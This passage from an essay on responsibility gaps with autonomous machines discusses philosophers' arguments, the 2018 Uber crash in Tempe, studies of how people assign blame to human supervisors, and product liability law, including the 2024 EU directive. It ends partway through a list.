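The commanding officer knew there was a risk when he sent the aircraft out. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, his orders do not determine what it does, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish him for the harm it causes.

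The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow thinks nothing can be responsible unless we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering we would take seriously. For the aircraft to count as punished, we would have to feel that we had gravely wronged it if we later found that another one had dropped the bomb. No machine in existence or in development at the time came close to meeting this condition.

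Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because an army that fights justly must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that an army that cannot do this treats its enemies like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes decisions his commander does not control but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment.

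The comparison also counts against his argument. A warlord who gives a twelve-year-old a rifle cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't know which villagers the boy would shoot. We blame him for recruiting the boy and for the killings too.

Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict what it will do, using it may be enough like firing long-range artillery, where the officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The gap appears only when a machine chooses in some fuller sense without being a moral agent. The roofing robot is unpredictable but doesn't choose in that sense, so by Sparrow's reasoning the roofing firm is still responsible for the risk it took. Matthias would excuse the firm because it could not have foreseen the stacking.

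### The decision to release the machine

The most direct reply to Matthias is that people controlled the decision to release the machine and knew in general what could go wrong. Similarly, a drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but we blame him for the death as well as the drinking.

Matthias considers a version of this in a note about lifts. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for a particular failure. The drunk driver case suggests that the two are closely connected. If it was wrong to release a machine because it might injure people below, whoever released it can be to blame when it does. But this reply fails if the manufacturer was right to sell the robot, because then there is no earlier fault to blame it for.

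Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this but deny that it leaves a responsibility gap. In their view, nobody is to blame for some harms, and blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or whoever else allowed the machine to be too dangerous. They think we should instead ask whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. If it isn't, the machine has what they call a control gap, because it controls its own behaviour less well than it should. A roofing robot that cannot detect people below may have a control gap before it hurts anyone. Engineers can do something about a control gap, unlike a lack of people to blame.

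*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) also denies the gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. The passer-by might first be angry with the robot, then with the foreman when she hears that he ignored two earlier slips, and finally with the manufacturer when she learns that it knew about the habit. This is a realistic description of how people assign blame, but a mob can also shift its blame flexibly and settle on someone who doesn't deserve it. We still need to know whether the person blamed deserves it, which brings back the question of control.

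In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. Both questions are hard to answer. Unpredictability alone doesn't seem to create a gap, since a farmer can't foresee everything his bull will do, yet few people think that bulls create responsibility gaps. A company can be made to explain itself, or to fit a sensor, without anyone first establishing that it deserves blame, so a gap wouldn't necessarily leave victims without an explanation or let companies become careless.

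### One job in 10,000

Suppose the manufacturer knew that the robot would drop tiles into the street on one job in 10,000, but did not know how. Matthias thinks such figures don't settle who is responsible when a machine makes an error. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, a given lift may still make errors.

He is right that the figure doesn't predict what will happen on a particular roof. But it is highly relevant to the manufacturer's decision to sell the robots. If they do 50,000 jobs a year, the manufacturer should expect about five such accidents, and the chance of a year without any is less than 1%. It could claim to be surprised that the tiles fell from a stack by the gutter, but not that tiles fell.

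Whether the manufacturer is to blame depends on what it did with this knowledge. If a barrier would have kept people clear, and the manufacturer neither supplied one nor told firms to use one, it is to blame for the injury even though it never thought of the stacking. Suppose instead that human roofers drop tiles into the street on one job in 2,000, or about 25 times in the same 50,000 jobs. If the manufacturer also insisted on a barrier and could not reasonably have made the robot any safer, it was probably right to sell the robot. If a tile hurts a passer-by anyway, nobody has wronged her, though the firm may still owe her an explanation and compensation.

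Matthias discusses a program of this kind, which looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. He says the designers cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limitations beforehand, and that society has accepted the risk because it expects the benefits to outweigh it. No responsibility seems to be missing here, provided someone tells the patients how often the program is wrong.

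Having no grounds for any estimate is usually a worse excuse, because a company that has no idea how often its robot drops tiles should not allow it above a street. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 test jobs without a failure, on roofs like the ones its customers have. Even this would not be enough for a robot that keeps learning, because after two days on a steep roof it may behave differently than it did in the tests. The manufacturer could turn off the learning before the sale, restrict it to matters that don't affect safety, or sell the robot only for closed sites.

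A manufacturer still has a good excuse if it had sound reasons for its estimate but something went wrong that nobody could have suspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who, as an experiment, released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself. It spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were so new that one can doubt whether he was negligent, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. Similarly, the first manufacturer whose robot learns to stack tiles by the gutter may be blameless, but the next one ought to know of the danger from the accident report.

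### Can someone step into the gap?

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should think of these machines as collaborating with people rather than acting on their own. He grants self-driving cars and military robots a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but says they exercise it under people who start, supervise and manage the collaboration. On this view, the roofing robot would be something like a junior member of the crew. The firm picked the job, set the goal and could have stopped the work, so we hold the firm responsible when a tile falls.

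This explains why the firm cannot treat the robot as a stranger who happened to be on the roof. It helps less in deciding who is to blame, since a foreman who trains and watches an apprentice properly isn't to blame for everything the apprentice does. It may also be unclear who is managing the robot if the manufacturer changes its software overnight.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think he overlooks the possibility that someone could volunteer to be responsible. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do, even if she could not control them. Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can also take responsibility after the event.

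If an officer volunteers to answer for harm a machine causes, it is fairer to ask her to face the consequences, and the victims' families have someone to question. But volunteering doesn't make her guilty, any more than a mother becomes a thief by offering to go to prison in place of her son. An army or a company might also find it cheaper to pay a volunteer than to make its machines safer, so it would have to choose someone with the power to withdraw the machines.

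In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) denies that there is any gap. By responsibility he means moral answerability, which does not require blame. He holds that a person owes others an account of a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this reaction using John Gardner's view that when we fail to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver, who had a duty to avoid hitting anyone, should tell the parents what happened and assure them that he had been careful. If everyone knows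 he was not at fault, a short answer may be enough.

With an autonomous vehicle, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Kiener thinks the engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, regulators and designers who contributed, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. An engineer whose faulty backup system never came into operation is not answerable, since it caused nothing. Kiener concludes that we face an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is how to deal with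 it.

Kiener is persuasive about what the lorry driver owes the parents. But in the roof case, a dozen people might each tell the passer-by, truthfully, that they did their best. The firm should at least appoint one person to find out what happened and explain it to her. She would still have nobody to blame, but Kiener doesn't claim that she would. Matthias himself says that being responsible can mean either that a person should be able to explain their conduct or that they are a fair target of reactions such as resentment. Kiener gives good reasons to think that people can be responsible in the first sense without having had control over the outcome. It would still be unfair to resent someone for a harm they took every reasonable step to prevent.

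### Four gaps under one name

Much of this disagreement is between people who are discussing different things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps, each of which could arise on or near the roof.

| Gap | What is missing | A case involving the roofing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone took reasonable care and the tile fell anyway |
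| Moral accountability | People who can make sense of their own part in what happened and explain it to others | The foreman cannot say why he trusted the robot so close to the gutter |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | A council lets a program decide which pavements may stay open, and cannot tell residents why it chose theirs |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duties in advance and are able and willing to carry them out | The engineers assumed that the firm would close the pavement, while the firm assumed that the robot could see people |

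Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability. Kiener's answerability is closer to moral accountability, so he and Matthias can both be right about the roofing robot. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's question about acceptable risk belongs with active responsibility, because somebody has to answer it before the machine starts operating. Compensation may be what the passer-by needs most, but it does not remove any of the four gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for meaningful human control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

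Of the four gaps, a lack of active responsibility does the most damage, because it causes accidents. Someone is usually to blame for these accidents. The engineers, for example, could have asked the firm about the pavement. A true gap in culpability is rarer and less worrying, because it arises only when everyone has done what they should.

### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks it can even be good for nobody to be responsible. Some moral choices are tragic because there are weighty considerations on each side and no option satisfies them all. Suppose a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it equally. Danaher describes three ways of coping. The doctor can persuade herself that the choice was not really tragic, leave it to somebody else, or make it herself and live with having done so. Each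 has a drawback. If she leaves the choice to a colleague, he bears the burden instead, but a machine could make it without distress. Danaher thinks we get this benefit only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

The proposal would spare some doctors much pain. But people still have to decide what the machine will count, such as age, the chance of survival or time on the waiting list, so the tragic choice may move to whoever writes that list. The patients' families can reasonably ask that person to defend it. A hospital could also start calling a shortage of beds tragic when it had chosen not to pay for more. A benefits office uses its software the same way when the clerk says that the system decided. Danaher's argument works best when every option is seriously bad and better planning could not have prevented the choice, which is not true of stacking tiles near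 a gutter.

### Harms with no individual author

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who was responsible, even if no learning machine was involved. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia's classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, testing was inadequate, the interface was confusing, and people were slow to investigate reports of accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

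Many people could have acted differently, so somebody may still have been at fault, but the case shows that unclear responsibility is older than machine learning. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, similarly doubts that AI makes our practice of holding people responsible significantly worse, because that practice was already flawed.

Two papers from 2025 study such cases mathematically. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts a person as responsible for a bad outcome if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In one example, a dance team must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann turns up in red, Bob in white and Charles in blue, and the judges disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed a match alone, so nobody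 is responsible. If Ann chooses last and knows what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she is responsible if she doesn't.

Making decisions one after another does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot grant it. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency either, since the governor might have refused. So when the board turns down an innocent prisoner, neither the board nor the governor is responsible in this sense for the execution.

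*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) assigns the board second-order responsibility, meaning that the board is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have had the power to save the prisoner and would have been responsible for refusing.

The roofing robot can produce the same pattern. Suppose the passer-by is safe only if the manufacturer fits a sensor and the firm then switches it on, and that the firm has no other way to protect her.

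| Manufacturer | Firm | Outcome | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the sensor | Switches it on | No injury | Nobody needs to be |
| Fits the sensor | Leaves it off | Injury | The firm, which could have prevented it |
| Leaves the sensor out | Has nothing to switch on | Injury | The manufacturer, at the second order |

With more decision-makers, there can be third and higher orders of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that if everyone acts once, in a fixed sequence, and some combination of choices would have avoided the harm, then someone is always responsible at an order no higher than the number of people involved. Computing whether a given number of orders is enough can be very hard. The question has the form "for every set of choices, is there an option such that, whatever the others do…", and each further order adds two more nested clauses.

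This proof does not refute Matthias, because its definition of responsibility does not consider what the agent knew. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind him. In their model, the uncle alone is responsible, because he could have driven on and the lorry could not have stopped in time. Few people would blame him. By the same definition, a manufacturer is responsible for any injury it could have prevented by keeping its robot off the market, however carefully it tested the robot.

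The definition is more useful for planning than for assigning blame. Before the robot starts work, the manufacturer and the firm can check whether anyone could still prevent an accident if the others make mistakes. If no one could, they can change the order of decisions, for instance by having the foreman inspect the roof before the pavement reopens. Giving him that responsibility is fair only if he knows what to look for and has the authority to keep the pavement closed.

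## Whether a human supervisor can carry the responsibility

A foreman who watches the roofing robot all day with his thumb on a stop button can fairly be blamed for an accident only if he had a real chance to prevent it. If the robot almost never goes wrong, he may not be able to stay alert for eight hours, and he may not know what to look for. His presence makes the robot seem like a tool with him as its user, and it lets people ask why he didn't press the button when a tile fell. But unless he could have prevented the fall, it doesn't close the gap that Matthias describes.

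### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and be morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but engineers could not design for it without knowing what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it. They point out that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not control anything important.

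Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of going outdoors may see good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go out, so the process that keeps them inside does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond to reasons, but the process behind them is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions.

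The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be a system that would have responded properly if the facts had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a roofing robot that had learned to stop for high-visibility jackets might pass every test on a building site and then fail to stop for a schoolchild who isn't wearing one.

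The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car that cannot cope with pedestrians or cyclists is arguably still under meaningful human control if it runs only in lanes closed to both, because the road layout makes up for what the car cannot do. To meet the tracing condition as well, someone in charge of the lanes would have to know why they must stay closed and accept that she would be answerable for letting a cyclist in.

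Their example of failure is an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to military commanders. The commanders accept this responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any harm, but nobody meets the tracing condition, because it requires at least one person to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use.

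Passing both tests does not make a system good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and still uses it for an unlawful attack may have it fully under control, which makes him easier to blame. People who disagree about which moral reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant ones.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed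 the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Looking down |
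| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

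The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it treated her as a series of new objects as she walked steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to look out for them.

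Uber had added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If the system's maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it would not brake hard to make the collision less severe, and Uber relied on the operator to do that. But by the time the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, and nobody could have reacted in time.

Vasquez could have acted without an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. The phone's records show that it was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show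 no interaction at the time. According to Fox News, her lawyers later claimed in court that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the programme played.

Uber had removed several other protections. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its own system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

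About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB does not assign blame, but it names a probable cause, which in this case was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

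In 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported.

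The car clearly failed the tracking test, since it did not respond properly to a person crossing the road. It is less clear whether the tracing test was met. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. On paper, then, one person understood both what the car could do and what she was responsible for. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want designers to find out whether people can and will do their part in practice. Uber had some evidence about this, because in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though it checked infrequently. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, but investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at the recordings of Vasquez.

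### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a "moral crumple zone" as a person who absorbs the blame when a system fails, although she had little control over it. This can happen to people in Vasquez's position. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, at the person's expense.

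Vasquez only partly fits the description. She had a clear view and a working brake, and she broke a rule that Uber had taught her. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. That isn't reasonable, but Vasquez didn't need to respond instantly, because Herzberg was visible for several seconds. A better example would be an operator who watched the road, reasonably believed that the car was about to slow down, and learned otherwise from an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

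Still, her task was harder than ordinary driving. A driver who sees someone in the road brakes, but a supervisor first has to judge whether the car has detected the person, and Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Any time she spent waiting to see what the car would do used up part of her two to four seconds.

People are also very poor at monitoring automation for failures, according to decades of research cited by the NTSB on air traffic control, industrial monitoring and other work. They are worse at it when failures are rare, so improving a machine can make its supervisor less reliable. Suppose a machine needs a human to intervene once in every 1,000 hours. A supervisor who works 40 hours a week will see a failure about every six months, and she has to be as alert for it as she was on her first day. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with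 the system driving.

People who are paying attention may also trust a machine over their own judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after mistaking it for a military aircraft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian. They did not object, because their captains assumed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis system had given its crew information they lacked.

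More recent evidence suggests that the problem also arises outside long shifts and warships. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This would not happen if people reliably corrected the system's mistakes and left its right answers alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. These experiments suggest that a supervisor needs to be good at something the machine is bad at, though they do not test whether anyone can stay vigilant for months.

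This makes lapses like watching television at the wheel foreseeable, though it doesn't excuse them. Uber was relying on Vasquez's attention after removing other safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. Vasquez deserves some blame, and so do the people who made those decisions. Elish's term applies because prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

### Whom people blame

People other than prosecutors also look first at the human. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to override. The researchers varied who had which role and who made a mistake. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, as when the machine failed to brake and the person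 failed to step in, participants blamed the person more than the machine.

This could be a reasonable judgement because, if machines cannot deserve blame, the person is the only one of the two who can. But the machine's mistake usually results from a decision by its manufacturer, and people who overlook the mistake may never ask about that decision. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to make such cars safe.

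Supervisors also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

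Participants with a single action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six (p < 0.001 for the overall effect). They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Having two actions rather than six made no significant difference. In the first nine videos, participants with one action made the best decisions, which is unsurprising because the system had chosen for them. Cutting the list from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve decisions, so in this experiment the support made the drone safer only when it left the person nothing to decide.

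Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. They call such an option a pseudo-choice and warn designers against adding one just to make somebody seem to be in charge.

Their own results show why this is tempting. No choice of action could have saved the drone in the tenth video, yet people who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible for the crash than people who had only one. Part of the difference may come from earlier videos, in which people with more actions made more mistakes. But the result suggests that a company could make a supervisor feel guilty by giving her extra buttons, even if the buttons do nothing.

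Faas and colleagues also infer that participants treated the AI system as a moral agent, because they rated it about as responsible as its developer. The wording of the question makes this doubtful, because participants may have meant only that the system helped cause the crash. The paper's abstract also reports no change in the system's ratings between the groups, but its results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

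Both experiments measure what people think about blame, and people can be wrong about it. Whether a supervisor deserves blame depends on what she could have noticed, what she could have done, and whether it would have worked. How guilty she feels doesn't settle this, because she may feel nothing about an accident that happened while she was watching television, or feel terrible about one she had no chance to prevent.

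### What a designer owes a supervisor

The answers to those questions depend largely on people who finished their work before the supervisor started hers. A manufacturer that relies on a supervisor therefore owes her the means to do the job, beginning with enough time.

Engineers can often work out how much time a supervisor needs. With the braking police measured at the Tempe site, a car travelling at 44 miles an hour can stop in about 70 feet, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. If an alert supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the warning has to come at least 2.6 seconds before impact. If the machine cannot give that much warning, it has to brake by itself. Uber changed its system to do this after the crash. The roofing robot is easier to supervise because it can stop and wait for the foreman to look.

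The supervisor also needs information, above all about what the machine has failed to understand. Uber's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, which would not have told Vasquez that the system kept changing its classification of the object ahead. But constant warnings are no better, because people learn to ignore them, as the operator of the Therac-25 did. The supervisor needs some information before work begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. The foreman should spend a day with the robot on a low roof over an empty yard to see how it goes wrong. Because real failures are rare, the firm could also stage harmless ones from time to time to keep him in practice.

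The foreman also needs the authority to act on what he sees. A stop button is not much use if his manager complains about every delay. He should be able to stop the robot when he is merely unsure, and to refuse to watch four robots at once if he can watch only two. After the crash, Uber began letting any employee in its self-driving division request a halt to testing over a safety concern. It also planned for inattention, rather than only punishing it, by putting a second person back in each car, limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and fitting a device that chimes when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

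Finally, at least one of the supervisor's options must be able to prevent the harm. Suppose the robot has already stacked tiles by the gutter and asks the foreman to approve its next step. If he can only answer yes or no, the tiles stay where they are. He needs to be able to have them moved, or to close the pavement until they are. If only one action is safe and the robot can identify it reliably, the manufacturer should have the robot take that action without asking, and the manufacturer rather than the foreman should answer for the result.

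## How law and professional codes treat products, agents and persons

The passer-by injured by the falling tile has medical bills, and the foreman and the manufacturer disagree about who is responsible. What she must prove to make someone else pay depends on whether a hammer, a roofer or a robot caused her injury.

### One injury, three claims

If the hammer's head flew off and injured a passer-by, she can rely on strict liability, a duty to compensate that doesn't depend on proof of fault. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California applied strict liability to a home power tool that had thrown a piece of wood at a man's forehead, and in 1969 it extended the protection to bystanders. Britain has had a similar rule since the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that a consumer must prove that the product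 was defective, but not that the producer was at fault. The passer-by therefore has to show that the hammer was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to find out who fitted the head or whether he was careless.

If the roofer left his net in the van, she can claim from the roofing firm. Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. She must prove that the roofer was careless and that his carelessness caused the injury, but not that the firm did anything wrong. If he had thrown the tile at a personal enemy, the firm would have a better defence, because the act would have had little to do with his job.

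This second rule does not apply to the robot. An employer is liable for an employee's legal wrong, but a robot cannot commit one, because negligence is a failure to take the care one owes and a robot has no legal duties. The passer-by must therefore show that the machine was defective or that a person was careless.

| What happened | Whom she can sue | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The hammer's head flew off | The manufacturer | The hammer was defective, and the defect caused her injury |
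| The roofer left his net in the van | The firm, as his employer | He was careless at work, and this caused her injury |
| The robot stacked tiles by the gutter | The robot's manufacturer | The robot was defective, and the defect caused her injury |
| The robot stacked tiles by the gutter | The firm | The firm was careless in choosing, setting up or watching the robot, and this caused her injury |

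The two claims about the robot look no harder than the others until she tries to say what was wrong with it.

### Why a machine that learns is hard to call defective

American lawyers usually distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the factory was careful. One hammer in a batch might lack the wedge that holds its head on, for example. A whole product line has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product has a warning defect if the manufacturer left out instructions that would have reduced such a risk, for example by failing to mention that a hammer can chip when it strikes another hammer. European and British courts instead ask one general question, whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but they look at much the same facts.

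None of the three fits the roofing robot well. Every robot left the factory with the same program, which found quicker ways of working, as its engineers intended. Only this robot stacks tiles by the gutter, so it differs from the others as the hammer without a wedge does, but unlike that hammer it doesn't depart from any drawing.

A claim about design is more promising. The passer-by can propose an alternative that costs almost nothing, a rule against putting tiles within a metre of the roof's edge. The manufacturer will reply that the rule is obvious only in hindsight. Much then depends on whether the court requires that this particular stack was foreseeable, or only that tiles would sometimes be left where they could fall. The second test is fairer to the passer-by, because the manufacturer chose not to specify where the tiles went.

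No one could have warned the firm about the gutter, because no one knew of the robot's habit. The manufacturer could have warned the firm that the robot forms habits, but the foreman would still have had little idea where to look.

Courts have also traditionally judged a product as it was when it left the manufacturer. Under the European directive of 1985, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist then. The robot had never stacked a tile by a gutter when it was sold, so the manufacturer could claim that the defect arose later, on the customer's roof. The passer-by could answer, more convincingly, that the robot was defective from the start because its design let it learn dangerous behaviour, though she might have to pay an expert to make that argument.

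The expert would also have difficulty, because a lawyer can bring the broken hammer to court, but the robot's learned program may have changed again before anyone examines it. CMS's *Product Liability reform* lists opacity, autonomy and latency as features that could make claims about AI difficult in Britain. The gutter habit has all three, since outsiders cannot read it, no person chose it, and it appeared only after two days of work.

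### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and deals with several of these problems. It entered into force in December 2024, and according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so a robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it drops a tile in 2030.

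"Product" now includes software, whether it is built into a machine or downloaded, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. According to the European Parliament's summary, online platforms can also be liable for defective products sold through them.

A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, but courts must now consider how its ability to go on learning affects that safety. According to the directive's preamble, people can legitimately expect manufacturers to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer therefore has little basis for arguing that it isn't liable because the robot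 developed the gutter habit by itself.

The timing rule also changes. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, courts look at the product as it was when it left that control, and being able to send software updates counts as control. A manufacturer that sends the robot monthly updates therefore cannot escape liability by showing that faulty software arrived after the sale, or that the robot was safe until it needed an update that never came. A firm that substantially modifies the robot without the manufacturer's involvement takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modified product. The roofing firm may take on this liability if it disables the robot's sensor to make it work faster.

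Two further rules help the passer-by with evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs and test results, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
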